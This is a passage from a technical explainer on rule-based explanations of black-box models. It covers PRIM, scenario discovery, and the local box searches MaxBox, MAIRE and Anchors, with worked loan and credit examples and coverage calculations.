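PRIM gives a global explanation of a black-box model when it is run on the model's output instead of the observed outcome. The analyst draws rows from a sampling distribution, queries the model on each, and runs PRIM on the rows and their predictions. In the bank example, the boxes show where the model predicts high risk rather than where borrowers default.

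The established use of this idea is scenario discovery, where the black box is a simulation. Bryant, in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes the purpose as helping decision-makers hedge against conditions that may lead to unacceptable policy outcomes. Often nobody knows how likely those conditions are, or people disagree about it. Analysts then usually sample the inputs uniformly, so a box with 10% coverage contains 10% of the simulated futures, but 10% is not the probability that its conditions will occur.

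The 882 simulation runs in the EMA Workbench tutorial come from a study of a renewable-energy policy with nine uncertain inputs. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert applied PRIM to this study in 2010, and the tutorial repeats their analysis with α = 0.1. The pure box, whose 45 runs are all of interest, restricts six inputs. Like Bryant and Lempert's analysis, the tutorial uses the wider box, which restricts only four inputs and contains 87 runs, 67 of them of interest.

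One of the four conditions, a lower limit on the cost of cellulosic fuel, contributes little. Without it, the box holds 95 runs, 68 of them of interest. The tutorial's significance test treats the 87 runs in the narrower box as independent draws, each with a 68/95 chance of being of interest. Under that assumption, 67 or more would be of interest about 16% of the time, so the tutorial judges the condition not significant and drops it. This leaves the following box:

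| Input | Range in the data | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Total biomass | 450 to 998 | 450 to 756 |
| Demand elasticity | −0.80 to −0.20 | −0.42 to −0.20 |
| Biomass backstop price | 90 to 200 | 150 to 200 |

The policy is vulnerable when biomass is scarce, demand responds only weakly to prices, and the fallback supply is expensive. The box has a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.76. In the tutorial's ten reruns of PRIM on random resamples of the data, these three inputs appeared in the box every time, and cellulosic cost appeared nine times. A condition can therefore appear in most resamples and still add little to the precision.

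A second search, on the remaining 787 runs, found no useful box, so the 21 runs of interest among them remain unexplained. The best candidate scored 0.35, well below the required 0.8. The tutorial calls this score coverage, but it must be precision, because it equals 17/48, which cannot be a share of 21 runs.

### Several separate regions

PRIM removes slices only from the outside of a box, so it cannot cut out a gap in the middle. Suppose a model predicts high risk when a feature lies between 1 and 3 or between 7 and 9, on a scale from 0 to 10 with evenly spread points. Peeling soon trims the box to the range from 1 to 9, where its precision is 0.5. Every slice PRIM can remove next consists entirely of high-risk points, so peeling either side lowers precision by the same amount.

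If the next peels all come from the same side, precision falls to 0.33 by the time one region is gone, then climbs to 1 as the gap is peeled away. If they alternate, both regions shrink at the same rate and the box ends up in the gap, between 3 and 7, with a precision of 0. A repeated search can find a second region only if the first search has isolated one.

Polonik and Wang (2010), in *PRIM analysis*, made the first thorough study of PRIM's statistical properties and found several shortcomings. According to Liu, Díaz–Pachón and Rao (2026), in *PRIM-cipal components analysis*, the study showed that PRIM could not tell apart two peaks in a mixture of normal distributions, even with only two features.

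PRIM can avoid this failure. In simulations with two equally large target boxes, Ott and Hapfelmeier found that PRIM was among the best methods unless the boxes lay at the edge of the data. However, they gave PRIM the true size and number of the boxes and tried 50 peeling fractions, which is more help than most users could provide.

Dazard and Rao proposed a remedy in 2010, Local Sparse Bump Hunting, which first uses a decision tree to divide the input space into parts that each contain at most one peak. PRIM then searches each part separately. This works only if the tree separates the peaks, which is difficult for some arrangements. For example, when high regions occupy diagonally opposite corners, as on a chessboard, no single split improves the tree's fit, so the tree may not find a useful place to start.

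### Correlated features

If loan amount and duration rise and fall together, the slice with the highest amounts and the slice with the longest durations contain nearly the same applicants, and which one PRIM removes depends on a few data points. The final rule may restrict only one of the features, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the other does not matter. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues report that Friedman and Fisher showed that PRIM tends to behave poorly when features are highly correlated.

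One option is to rotate the data first, using principal component analysis to replace the original features with uncorrelated weighted sums of them. PRIM then cuts along these new axes, which also helps when the region of interest is tilted relative to the original axes. But each condition in the resulting rule restricts a weighted sum of, say, amount, duration and age, which is much harder to read than a limit on one feature. Ter Horst and colleagues add that the rotation works poorly with categorical data.

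Díaz-Pachón and colleagues combined the rotation with fastPRIM, a faster form of peeling that trims all sides at once. For normally distributed data with its peak at the centre, one calculation gives the final box. To keep a share β of the points with p features, the box spans the central share β^(1/p) of each feature's values. With two features and β = 0.25, that is the middle half of each. The shortcut requires knowing where the peak is, but a model's high predictions can lie anywhere, so it is of little use for explaining a black box.

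There is also no single best choice of components to cut, because a tight region can reasonably be defined by small volume or by low overall spread. Liu and colleagues proved for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal, that cutting along the components with the smallest variance gives the box with the smallest volume. Cutting along those with the largest variance leaves the least spread in the data as a whole. These results concern where data points are concentrated, not where an outcome is high.

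Liu and colleagues also call PRIM "painfully slow" because every peel compares two slices per numeric feature. With nine numeric features and 58 peels, that is 1,044 comparisons, which a computer handles quickly. The slowness matters more for genetic data with thousands of features.

### Small samples

The slices get smaller as the box shrinks, so the later decisions rest on less evidence. Arzamasov gives the size of the slice after j peels as

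n = α(1 − α)^j N

where N is the number of points at the start. If a share μ of the outcomes in that part of the input space is positive, the variance of the estimated share is μ(1 − μ)/n. With 1,000 points and α = 0.05, the first slice holds 50 points, but after 30 peels a slice holds only about 11. For μ = 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.12. PRIM is then more likely to cut the wrong side, and a new sample from the same simulation can lead to a quite different box.

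PRIM can return a box even when the outcome does not depend on the features. Ott and Hapfelmeier tested this on 250 generated observations whose outcome had a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When they specified only the size of the box, PRIM returned one in every run. When they required a mean outcome of at least 2, it returned one in 5% to 11% of runs.

Resampling can make the search less dependent on one set of points. In *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) note that PRIM is a hill-climbing method, which can get stuck at a local optimum. Their variant runs PRIM many times, each time on a random resample of the data and a random subset of the features. It keeps a box only if no other box is at least as good on both precision and recall. Arzamasov points out that "bagging" is a misnomer, because bagging averages several models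 and this procedure only selects among boxes. Friedman and Fisher had already suggested the resampling part under the name "bumping".

The benefit of combining runs varies. On the diabetes data, Ott and Hapfelmeier combined ten resamples with 50 peeling fractions and saw only a small improvement over a single run. In their experience, trying several peeling fractions matters more than resampling. Arzamasov addresses the shortage of points directly by training a model on the simulation runs that needs less computation than the simulation, then using it to label many more points for PRIM.

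### Comparison with decision trees

Decision trees are the main alternative to PRIM, since each leaf of a tree is also a box. But a tree divides the whole input space to make all its leaves as uniform as possible, while PRIM searches for one region at a time.

ter Horst and colleagues compared PRIM with CART on two artificial shapes with blurred edges, using 10,000 points each. One was a rectangle rotated by 45 degrees and the other a barbell, made up of two discs joined by a bar. The table adds the results for the energy-policy simulation in the EMA Workbench tutorial, with the two CART leaves that contain the most runs of interest taken together.

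| Data | Method | Boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Rotated rectangle | CART | 3 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Energy policy | PRIM | 1 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Energy policy | CART | 2 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Neither method scores better on both measures in any of the three cases. PRIM has the advantage of needing fewer boxes and letting a user choose a different trade-off from the same run. The researchers picked the PRIM boxes by hand, so the scores depend partly on their judgement. They also tested a tree that can split along slanted lines, but its rules were harder to read and its scores were not clearly better.

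Ott and Hapfelmeier compared PRIM with CART on simulated data with six features, in which they hid one or two boxes with a raised mean outcome. They varied box size, effect size and the number of observations. PRIM did better with small boxes, few observations and weak effects, while CART did better with larger boxes, stronger effects and boxes at the edge of the data.

When a central box held 5% of 250 observations and had a mean two standard deviations above the rest, PRIM reported a subgroup in 90% of runs, while a pruned tree did so in only 20%. PRIM's target mean was exactly that size, which helped it. When the true mean was above the target, PRIM tended to return boxes that were too large. On real data, the two methods can largely agree. In the diabetes records, CART's best leaf was glucose above 158 and body mass index above 30, with 92 women, 87% of whom had tested positive. The leaf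 uses two of PRIM's five features and is purer than the PRIM box, but it contains about 80 of the 268 positive cases, compared with 112 in the PRIM box.

### Current use and software

ter Horst and colleagues concluded in 2026 that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice for scenario discovery. The most widely used implementation is in the EMA Workbench, a Python toolkit. For R, Duong released a new version of the "prim" package in May 2026, which can search for regions with high and low outcomes in the same run.

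PRIM programs sometimes return different boxes for the same data. The EMA Workbench tutorial reports small numerical differences from Bryant and Lempert's published results. It attributes them mainly to its different peeling criterion, and also to how each program breaks ties between slices. The differences did not affect the conclusions in that case, but comparing published PRIM boxes requires knowing which criterion produced them.

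## How box searches are tied to a single prediction

PRIM looks for a high average outcome anywhere in the data, so its box may lie far from the row that a user wants explained. MaxBox has the same limitation in its original form. Dandl and colleagues adapted both algorithms, along with MAIRE, to one local problem:

maximise coverage(B) subject to precision(B) = 1 and x' ∈ B

This is stricter than the problem Anchors tries to solve, which usually allows up to 5% of points to disagree. Anchors only adds conditions that x' meets, so it needs no separate rule to keep x' in the box. PRIM and MaxBox need an explicit rule to avoid cutting x' out.

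The three adapted searches begin the same way. The user chooses a target interval, a quick scan narrows the area to search, and the model's predictions provide a label for every point in that area. The searches differ only in how they then move the edges of the box.

### The target interval

The target interval runs from a chosen distance below the prediction to a chosen distance above it:

Y' = [f(x') − ε_L, f(x') + ε_H]

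The two distances can differ. If the bank's model gives the 22-year-old customer a default probability of 0.42, and moderate risk means 0.3 to 0.6, then ε_L is 0.12 and ε_H is 0.18. The choice is more arbitrary for models without natural cut-offs. Dandl and colleagues' experiments used one standard deviation of the model's predictions on either side of f(x') for numeric outcomes and for problems with three or more classes. For two classes, they used probabilities from 0.5 to 1 for the predicted class.

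Widening the interval can only turn disagreeing points into agreeing ones, so the largest pure box never gets smaller. But the explanation then says less precisely what the model predicts inside the box. If the interval includes every possible prediction, the whole input space is one pure box and the explanation is uninformative.

With three or more classes, points within the same probability interval can also have different predicted classes. Suppose the model assigns x' to class A with a probability of 0.5, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A point with a probability of 0.35 for class A counts as agreeing with x', even if the model predicts class B with a probability of 0.6. Labelling points by predicted class avoids this problem for users who care about the class.

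### The largest local box

The next step changes one feature of x' at a time and holds the others fixed. For a numeric feature, the method tries evenly spaced values on both sides of x' and stops in each direction at the first one that moves the prediction out of the target interval. For a categorical feature, it tries every category and keeps those that leave the prediction inside the interval. Together, these ranges form the largest local box. The one-feature column of the table in the first section lists them for the loan customer, such as 2,127 to 8,424 euros for the amount.

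Dandl and colleagues prove that every solution to the local problem lies inside this box. A box that extended beyond the limit for the loan amount would contain a copy of the customer's row with only the amount changed to that limit. The prediction for that copy is outside the target interval, so the box would not be pure.

The search can therefore stay inside the largest local box without missing a solution. This holds even with a coarse grid. If the scan skips a narrow band of disagreeing values, the largest local box is bigger than necessary, which only leaves a larger region to search.

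Changes that don't alter the prediction when made one at a time may still alter it in combination, so the largest local box is not itself an explanation.

A user can also hold some features fixed at their values in x', for example because a person cannot change them. This leaves fewer edges to search and shortens the explanation, but it can leave very little data. If the customer's age stays fixed at 22, only training rows for 22-year-olds remain relevant. Instead of using training rows, the user can sample new points uniformly from the largest local box and query the model on them.

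To get 0/1 labels, the search queries the model once on each point it uses. PRIM, MaxBox and MAIRE then work with these labels without querying the model again.

### Local PRIM

The local version of PRIM peels until the box is pure, then pastes as long as it stays pure. With the peeling fraction of 0.05 that Dandl and colleagues used, the steps are:

1. Start with the largest local box and the labelled points inside it.
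2. For each numeric feature, take the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the points in the current box as candidate slices. If a slice would reach past x', cut it off at x'.
3. For each categorical feature, take every remaining category as a candidate slice, except the category of x'.
4. Remove the slice that leaves the highest precision. If several slices tie, remove the one that leaves the most points. If they still tie, pick one at random.
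5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every point in the box agrees with x'.
6. Form new slices just outside the box. On each side of a numeric feature, the slice extends far enough to add about 5% as many points as the box already holds. Each excluded category is also a slice.
7. Discard every slice that contains a disagreeing point. Add the one that gives the box the highest coverage, and break ties at random.
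8. Repeat steps 6 and 7 until no pure slice is left to add.

Suppose the largest local box holds 200 points, 150 of which agree, for a precision of 0.75. The ten largest loans include nine disagreeing points, so removing them leaves 149 agreeing points out of 190, a precision of 0.78. The housing category "own" has 40 points, 25 of which disagree. Removing it leaves 135 agreeing points out of 160, a precision of 0.84, so this is the better peel. The category "rent" cannot be removed because the customer rents.

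The age limits show how x' restricts the peeling. The youngest applicants are 19 and the customer is 22, so peeling from the lower end can remove only applicants aged 19 to 21. Peeling from the upper end can continue until the limit reaches 22.

Peeling can always reach a pure box, in which every point gets the same prediction as x'. The model gives identical rows the same prediction, so a point with a different prediction must differ from x' in at least one feature, and slicing along that feature can eventually remove it. The original PRIM stops when the box holds a minimum share of the data, and a person then chooses from the sequence of boxes. The local version chooses automatically and has no minimum size, so the final box may contain very few points.

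In the local version, pasting is also meant to increase coverage instead of the mean. The only condition is that precision stays at 1, so a pure box can still grow.

Because ties are broken at random, two runs on the same data can return different boxes. Ties are common because a slice holds few points. If the ten largest loans and the ten longest terms each include eight disagreeing points, removing either slice leaves the same precision and the same number of points. The random choice changes which points remain, and so changes every later slice. One run may end with a tight limit on the amount and a loose one on the term, and another with the reverse, so the customer could receive two different explanations of the same decision.

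Dandl and colleagues tested the robustness of each search by repeating it five times and measuring how much the boxes overlapped. They found that PRIM was not robust and attributed this to its random tie-breaking between slices. A fixed random seed makes a run repeatable, but the choice between tied slices remains arbitrary.

### What the ranges reveal about the model

The first section relied on two further theorems to interpret the loan customer's ranges. Both theorems are about ideal boxes, which a search may only approximate.

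One theorem states that a maximal box, which cannot grow and stay pure, does not restrict any feature the model does not use. Suppose the model does not use the purpose of the loan, but a box includes only loans for "car". Extending the box to "furniture" adds rows that each match a row already in the box except for the purpose. The model gives both rows the same prediction, so the larger box is still pure and the original one was not maximal. The proof applies only if the original box is pure, since adding points cannot make an impure box pure.

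The other theorem is that a pure box restricts every locally relevant feature. A feature is locally relevant if changing it alone can move the prediction for x' out of the target interval. If the box allowed all values of such a feature, it would also contain the changed version of x', whose prediction is outside the interval, so the box would not be pure.

The converse of each theorem is false. In the loan example, changing any one of age, job or housing alone never changes the customer's risk class, so none of the three is locally relevant. Yet the box limits age to 19–22, excludes unskilled jobs and allows only renting. If the box is maximal and pure, the first theorem implies that the model uses all three features, so each must affect the risk class only in combination with other changes. If the search stopped too early, some of these restrictions may be artifacts of the search.

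By contrast, the limits on the checking account, the amount and the duration do not depend on how well the search performed. Any pure box around the customer has to restrict these features, because each can change the prediction on its own.

A prediction can have several maximal boxes of very different sizes. A box may be unable to grow in any direction without becoming impure, even though a much larger pure box with different proportions also contains x'. Finding a maximal box is therefore easier than finding the one with the highest coverage.

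### Why the largest box is hard to find

Eckstein, Hammer and colleagues (2002) studied a general form of this search in *The Maximum Box Problem and its Application to Data Analysis*. The maximum box problem is to find a box that contains as many positive points as possible and no negative ones. They proved that the problem is NP-hard when the number of features is not fixed, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

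For a fixed number of features, finding the best box takes polynomial time, but the exponent is large. The best box can always shrink until each edge touches a positive point. With n points and d features, a search can try at most n positions for each of the 2d edges, or n^(2d) boxes, and count the points in each. For 100 points, that is 100 million boxes with two features and 10^36 with nine.

*Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension* (Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues, 2011) showed that the exponent of n in the running time probably has to grow with the number of features, d. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm can run in time proportional to a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor that depends only on d.

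The search is still hard when the box must contain x'. A fast method for this local problem would also solve the general problem, because an analyst could run it from each positive point and keep the largest box.

However, these results describe the worst case. Galatenko, Nersisyan and Zhuk (2019) point out in *NP-Hardness of the Problem of Optimal Box Positioning* that an NP-hard problem can still be easy on average. An exact search may be fast enough for a table with a few features and a few hundred relevant points.

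### MaxBox

MaxBox is such an exact search. Eckstein and colleagues built it for data analysis, where the points are observations with a known positive or negative outcome, and tested it on nine datasets. It uses branch and bound, which repeatedly splits a problem into smaller ones and discards those that cannot contain a better solution than the best found so far.

If a box contains a disagreeing point, any pure box inside it must exclude that point along at least one feature. MaxBox therefore picks one disagreeing point and creates smaller boxes, each of which ends just below the point or starts just above it in one feature. Louveaux and Mathieu note in *A combinatorial branch-and-bound algorithm for box search* that this can produce two new boxes per feature in the original algorithm, which they consider potentially prohibitive when there are many features.

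Dandl and colleagues made two main changes. They label points by the model's predictions instead of observed outcomes, and they discard every box that does not contain x'. Discarding those boxes also reduces the work, because a disagreeing point lies on one side of x' in any given feature, so only one of the two cuts along that feature can keep x' in the box. Each split therefore produces at most one new box per feature. Each categorical feature becomes a set of 0/1 columns, one per category, and the search treats each column as a feature.

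MaxBox uses an upper bound on coverage to decide which boxes to discard. Shrinking a box never adds points, so no pure box inside it can hold more agreeing points than the box itself. If a box holds no more agreeing points than the best pure box found so far, the search can drop it without splitting it.

This example uses only the loan customer's amount and duration, 4,000 euros over 30 months. The starting box contains 20 agreeing points and two disagreeing ones. The disagreeing points are a loan of 5,500 euros over 40 months and a loan of 3,000 euros over 34 months.

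| Box | Limits added | Agreeing points | Disagreeing points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 20 | 2 | split on the 5,500-euro loan |
| A | amount below 5,500 | 16 | 1 | split on the 3,000-euro loan |
| B | duration below 40 | 11 | 1 | discarded, since it cannot beat 13 |
| C | amount above 3,000 and below 5,500 | 13 | 0 | best pure box |
| D | amount below 5,500, duration below 34 | 9 | 0 | discarded, since 9 is less than 13 |

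The search returns box C without having to split box B. The order in which it processes boxes affects its speed, because a good pure box found early raises the standard that all other boxes have to meet. Until it finds a pure box, the adapted MaxBox works on the box that has been cut the most times, since that box is likely to become pure soonest. Afterwards, it prefers the box with the highest ratio of agreeing to disagreeing points.

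If MaxBox's search runs to the end, no other pure box around x' contains more of the evaluated agreeing points than the one it returns. PRIM doesn't guarantee this, because it follows a single path and never goes back to compare alternatives. But MaxBox's guarantee covers only the points it received. It cannot detect a disagreeing region between those points, and an exact search for the largest box tends to extend the box into areas with no evaluated points.

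MaxBox also allows no disagreeing points, so a single one can split a large box in two. Louveaux and Mathieu studied a more flexible problem, in which each point has a positive or negative value and the aim is to find the box with the highest total. If agreeing points count +1 and disagreeing points count −19, a box has a positive total only if its precision is above 0.95. At each step, their algorithm branches on whether one point is inside or outside the box, so every split has two branches regardless of the number of features.

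### MAIRE

MAIRE works in the opposite direction and grows a box outward from x'. Sharma, Reddy and colleagues (2020) designed it as an extension of Anchors for numeric features. Anchors has to cut such features into bins before the search, and a badly placed cut can hide the value at which the prediction changes. MAIRE instead lets the box's lower and upper limits on each feature move continuously. Unlike PRIM and MaxBox, it was designed from the start to explain single predictions.

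MAIRE uses gradient ascent to adjust the box. It calculates how a small movement of each edge would affect a score, then moves all the edges in the direction that improves the score. It takes the gradient with respect to the box's edges and doesn't need the model's gradient, so it still works on a black box.

Ordinary coverage is unsuitable for this purpose. It stays constant while an edge moves between two points and jumps when the edge passes one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Sharma and colleagues replace each yes-or-no comparison with a function that has a slight slope. With all features scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

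Γ(z) = 0.4 σ(15z) + 0.6 step(z)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and step(z) is 1 for positive z, 0 for negative z and 0.5 at zero. The result lies between 0.8 and 1 when z is positive and between 0 and 0.2 when z is negative.

For each feature, MAIRE applies Γ to the point's distance above the lower edge and to its distance below the upper edge. It averages the results over all features, subtracts 0.8 and applies Γ again. The resulting membership score should be close to 1 for a point inside the box and close to 0 for a point outside. Smooth coverage is the average score over all points. Smooth precision is the total score of the agreeing points divided by the total score of all points.

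The search then maximises

smooth coverage + λ₁ × s × smooth precision − λ₂ × (total distance by which the box misses x')

The switch s is 0 while the exact precision is above the required level and 2 when it is below. The box therefore grows regardless of precision until it takes in too many disagreeing points, after which precision also counts. The last term is zero as long as x' is inside the box. In the original experiments, Adam, a widely used gradient-based optimiser, needed about 2,500 steps on average to converge.

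Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of each part on two-dimensional shapes. When they set λ₂ to 0, the box moved to a nearby region with the same prediction and no longer contained x'. With λ₂ = 5, it stayed around x'. For a circular region, the box almost enclosed the circle at a required precision of 0.80 and was smaller at 0.95, because a square drawn around a circle has a precision of only 0.79. A box with a precision of 1 has to fit inside the circle, where it covers at most 64% of the area.

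Gradient ascent can also produce a box that is not the largest possible. In another test, x' lay outside a rectangular region, and the box could extend along either the full height or the full width of the space. MAIRE found the larger box, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it could equally have found the smaller one.

The smooth measures are less reliable than the theory suggests. Sharma and colleagues prove that smooth coverage differs from exact coverage by at most 1/(4D), where D is the number of features, if the constants in the function meet certain conditions. The constants they used meet those conditions only when there is a single feature. With 14 features, a point that lies outside the box in one feature but well inside it in the other 13 gets a membership score of about 0.97, almost as if it were inside.

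They also measured the error on 100 explanations for each of three datasets. The table shows the square root of each mean squared error, as a measure of the typical error.

| Dataset | Features | Typical error in coverage | Typical error in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

The differences in coverage are small, but an error of 0.3 to 0.6 is very large for precision, which can only range from 0 to 1. Sharma and colleagues call the differences insignificant and write that they shrink as the number of features grows, but the errors do not fall steadily and are highest for the dataset with 14 features. These errors can move the box's edges in a poor direction. They affect the reliability of the result less, because MAIRE uses the exact precision to decide when a box has become too impure.

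The original experiments also showed no clear benefit from avoiding bins. Sets of MAIRE explanations covered about as much of the Adult and Abalone data with bins as without them, and considerably more of the German credit data with bins. Sharma and colleagues call this result an anomaly that needs further investigation.

Dandl and colleagues changed MAIRE in three ways. They raised the required precision from 0.95 to 1. They let the box keep growing for 100 steps after its precision first falls below 1, then return the largest pure box found. They also allow the box to include any set of a feature's categories that contains the category of x'. The original rule either fixes a categorical feature at its value in x' or leaves it out, so it cannot express that the customer's job may be skilled or highly skilled but not unskilled.

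### Repairing a finished box

All three searches use a limited set of points to place the edges of a box. The finished box may include regions with no points where the model's prediction differs, or leave out neighbouring regions where the prediction is the same. Dandl and colleagues therefore added an optional step that repairs boxes from any method, including Anchors. They applied it to the MaxBox result in the loan example.

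The repair first samples new points uniformly from the box, 500 with the default settings, and queries the model on them. If any disagree, it peels:

1. Mark off a slice at each face of the box. For a numeric feature, the slice is 10% as wide as the feature's full range and never extends past x'. For a categorical feature, each category other than that of x' is a slice.
2. Sample 100 new points in each slice and query the model on them.
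3. Among the slices with disagreeing points, remove the one with the lowest precision relative to its size.
4. Repeat until every slice at the faces is pure.

It then pastes in a similar way. It samples 100 points in a slice just outside each face and adds the largest slice in which all the points agree. If no slice qualifies, it halves the slice width for numeric features and tries again, until the slices reach a minimum width.

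PRIM defines a slice by the share of existing points it contains, so a slice can be very wide where data is sparse. The repair step defines a slice by its width and fills it with new points, so the step can test areas that contain no original data.

Peeling works only from the outside, however. If a small disagreeing region lies in the middle of the box, the initial sample may detect it, but the repair stops once the slices at the faces are pure, so the region stays in the box. A slice can also pass by chance. If 3% of a slice disagrees, all 100 sampled points will still agree about 5% of the time.

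In the benchmark, the repair improved coverage and precision overall but required many more queries. It also made the results less repeatable, because each run draws new points and breaks ties at random. A user who needs to give the same explanation twice would have to store the box or fix the random seed.

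## What determines coverage: where the edges of a box may fall

Each method restricts where the edges of a box can fall. PRIM can place an edge at the limit of any slice, and MaxBox can place one next to any disagreeing point, but Anchors can place one only at a cut point between bins. These restrictions can affect coverage more than the quality of the search does. The effect is easiest to see in an invented model with a simple boundary, where every figure can be calculated exactly.

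### A rectangular approval region

Suppose a bank gives each applicant two independent scores, one for income and one for debt, each uniform from 0 to 100. The model approves an application if income is at least 35 and debt is at most 62. The explained instance x' has an income of 58 and a debt of 28, so the model approves it. The approval region is itself a box, and no larger pure box exists. It spans 65% of incomes and 62% of debts, so it covers 0.65 × 0.62 = 40.3% of applicants.

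Suppose Anchors could restrict a feature only to the bin that contains x'. With bins cut at the quartiles, those bins are incomes from 50 to 75 and debts from 25 to 50. The income condition has a precision of 0.62, because 38% of the applicants who meet it have too much debt, and the debt condition has a precision of 0.65. Neither is precise enough alone, so the rule needs both and covers 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of applicants, less than a sixth of what the best box covers.

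Finer bins reduce coverage further. With 20 bins per feature, the rule covers incomes from 55 to 60 and debts from 25 to 30, or 0.25% of applicants. If a rule needs conditions on k independent features, each with b equally full bins, its coverage is 1/b^k. For five features, that is 0.1% with four bins and 0.00003% with 20.

One-sided thresholds, which allow everything above a cut point or everything up to it, change the result. The quartile cut points then permit the rule "income above 50 and debt at most 50", which covers 25%. Lowering the income limit to the next cut point, 25, would reduce precision to 0.87, and raising the debt limit to 75 would reduce it to 0.83.

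With thresholds, finer bins allow a larger box. Twenty bins permit "income above 35 and debt at most 60", which is pure and covers 39%. A greedy search may still miss it because it ranks rules by precision alone. In the first round, every rule from "debt at most 30" to "debt at most 60" has a precision of 0.65, so which one the search keeps depends on sampling noise. The same happens in the next round with the income thresholds from 35 to 55, so the final rule can cover as little as 13.5%. A wide beam reduces this risk because it keeps several of the tied rules and compares the coverage of the anchors they lead to.

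PRIM does not need cut points. Suppose it starts from the full range, with the whole population as its data and a peeling fraction of 0.05. Each peel removes either the lowest incomes or the highest debts and leaves 95% of that feature's remaining range. Nine peels raise the lower income limit to 100 − 100 × 0.95⁹ = 37.0, and ten peels reduce the upper debt limit to 100 × 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9. After 19 peels, the box is pure and covers 0.95¹⁹ = 37.7% of the population.

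| Edges allowed | Income | Debt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (best pure box) | 35 to 100 | 0 to 62 | 40.3% |
| Own bin, 4 bins | 50 to 75 | 25 to 50 | 6.25% |
| Own bin, 20 bins | 55 to 60 | 25 to 30 | 0.25% |
| Thresholds, 4 bins (best pure rule) | 50 to 100 | 0 to 50 | 25% |
| Thresholds, 20 bins (best pure rule) | 35 to 100 | 0 to 60 | 39% |
| PRIM, α = 0.05 | 37.0 to 100 | 0 to 59.9 | 37.7% |

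PRIM loses a little coverage because the last peel on each side goes past the boundary. Pasting with slices of the same size can't correct this, because another 5% slice would move the income limit to 33.8 or the debt limit to 62.9, and either change would bring in rejected applicants. With 1% slices, pasting enlarges the box to 40.1%. The loss is at most 5% for each feature that needs a limit on one side, but it compounds, so with nine such features the final box could be as small as 63% of the best one.

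This example is unusually easy for the local searches of Dandl and colleagues, which begin with a scan that changes one feature at a time. With debt held at 28, the decision changes at an income of 35, and with income held at 58, it changes at a debt of 62, which are also the limits of the best box. On a grid with steps of 1, the scan stops at 34 and 63, so the largest local box already has a precision of 0.97 and the search only has to remove two thin strips. PRIM removes slightly too much, one 5% slice from each of these two sides, and ends at 37.5% coverage. An example with a rectangular region is therefore a better test of the scan than of the search that follows it.

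### Which numeric conditions Anchors allows

The difference between 6.25% and 25% makes it important to know which conditions Anchors uses. According to Dandl and colleagues, it either leaves a feature's full range open or fixes the feature at its value in x'. If the features are binned beforehand, the feature is held to the bin containing that value instead. They add that there is no established way to choose the bins and that the search cannot adjust them. For this reason, they consider Anchors unsuitable for their task and use it only as a baseline. Alibi's documentation suggests a similar restriction, describing the features in a candidate rule as held to the "same category or bin".

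The version of the code that Seldon publishes is more flexible because it uses one-sided thresholds, two of which can be combined. A feature's range can therefore be any unbroken run of bins that includes the bin of x'. For an income of 58 and quartile bins, the lower limit can be 0, 25 or 50 and the upper limit 75 or 100. That gives six possible ranges, compared with two if the range had to be either the bin of x' or the feature's full range.

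The examples in Ribeiro et al. (2018) are compatible with both descriptions. "FICO score ≤ 649" could be a threshold or the lowest bin, and "work hours > 45" could be a threshold or the highest bin. Anchor lengths are better evidence. In *Improving Anchor-based Explanations*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2020) tested Anchors on a two-feature dataset of concentric circles. If only own-bin conditions were allowed, no anchor could have had more than two. The average was 3.7 with quartile bins and 8.1 with one of the other binning methods, so their version of Anchors must have allowed several conditions on the same feature. An average of 8.1 also means that many conditions were redundant, because a lower and an upper limit on each feature require only four conditions.

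The criticism from Dandl and colleagues is therefore too strong for numeric features in this code, because a range can span many bins. It is still partly valid, because the range's ends can fall only on cut points. The distinction also affects how to read their benchmark, in which Anchors had 20 quantile bins per feature. That setting would severely reduce coverage if each condition restricted a feature to the instance's own bin, but only slightly if conditions were thresholds.

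Fixed cut points can even leave an instance without a valid rule. Suppose another applicant has an income of 36 and a debt of 28. The best pure box is the same as before and covers 40.3%. But with quartile bins, the only lower limit on income that includes this applicant is 25, and 10 of the 75 points above it lie in the rejection region. The precision of "income above 25 and debt at most 50" is therefore 0.87. Adding "income at most 50" lowers it to 0.60, and no other combination reaches 0.95. PRIM stops its last income peel at 36, because it may not cut off the applicant, and returns a pure box that covers 38.3%.

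### A diagonal boundary

Most models' boundaries do not run parallel to the axes. Suppose the bank's model instead approves an application whenever income is at least as high as debt, and x' has an income of 80 and a debt of 20. The model then approves the half of all applicants who fall in a triangular region.

In a pure box, the lowest income must now be at least as high as the highest debt. If both limits are at a, the box spans 100 − a points of income and a points of debt. Its area, a(100 − a), is largest at a = 50, so the largest pure box covers 25% of applicants. The other half of the approved applicants lie outside it, and no algorithm can add them to the box without also including rejected ones.

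The one-feature scan is much less helpful here. With debt held at 20, income can fall to 20, and with income held at 80, debt can rise to 80. The largest local box covers 64% of applicants but has a precision of only 0.72, because everyone in its low-income, high-debt corner is rejected.

A lower precision target allows the box to take in a small part of that corner. Take a symmetric box with sides of length s, as a fraction of the full range. Its rejected part is a triangle with two sides of length 2s − 1, so

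precision = 1 − (2s − 1)² ÷ (2s²)

Solving for s gives the largest box at each target:

| Required precision | Lowest income | Highest debt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0% |
| 0.99 | 46.2 | 53.8 | 28.9% |
| 0.95 | 40.6 | 59.4 | 35.3% |
| 0.90 | 35.6 | 64.4 | 41.5% |

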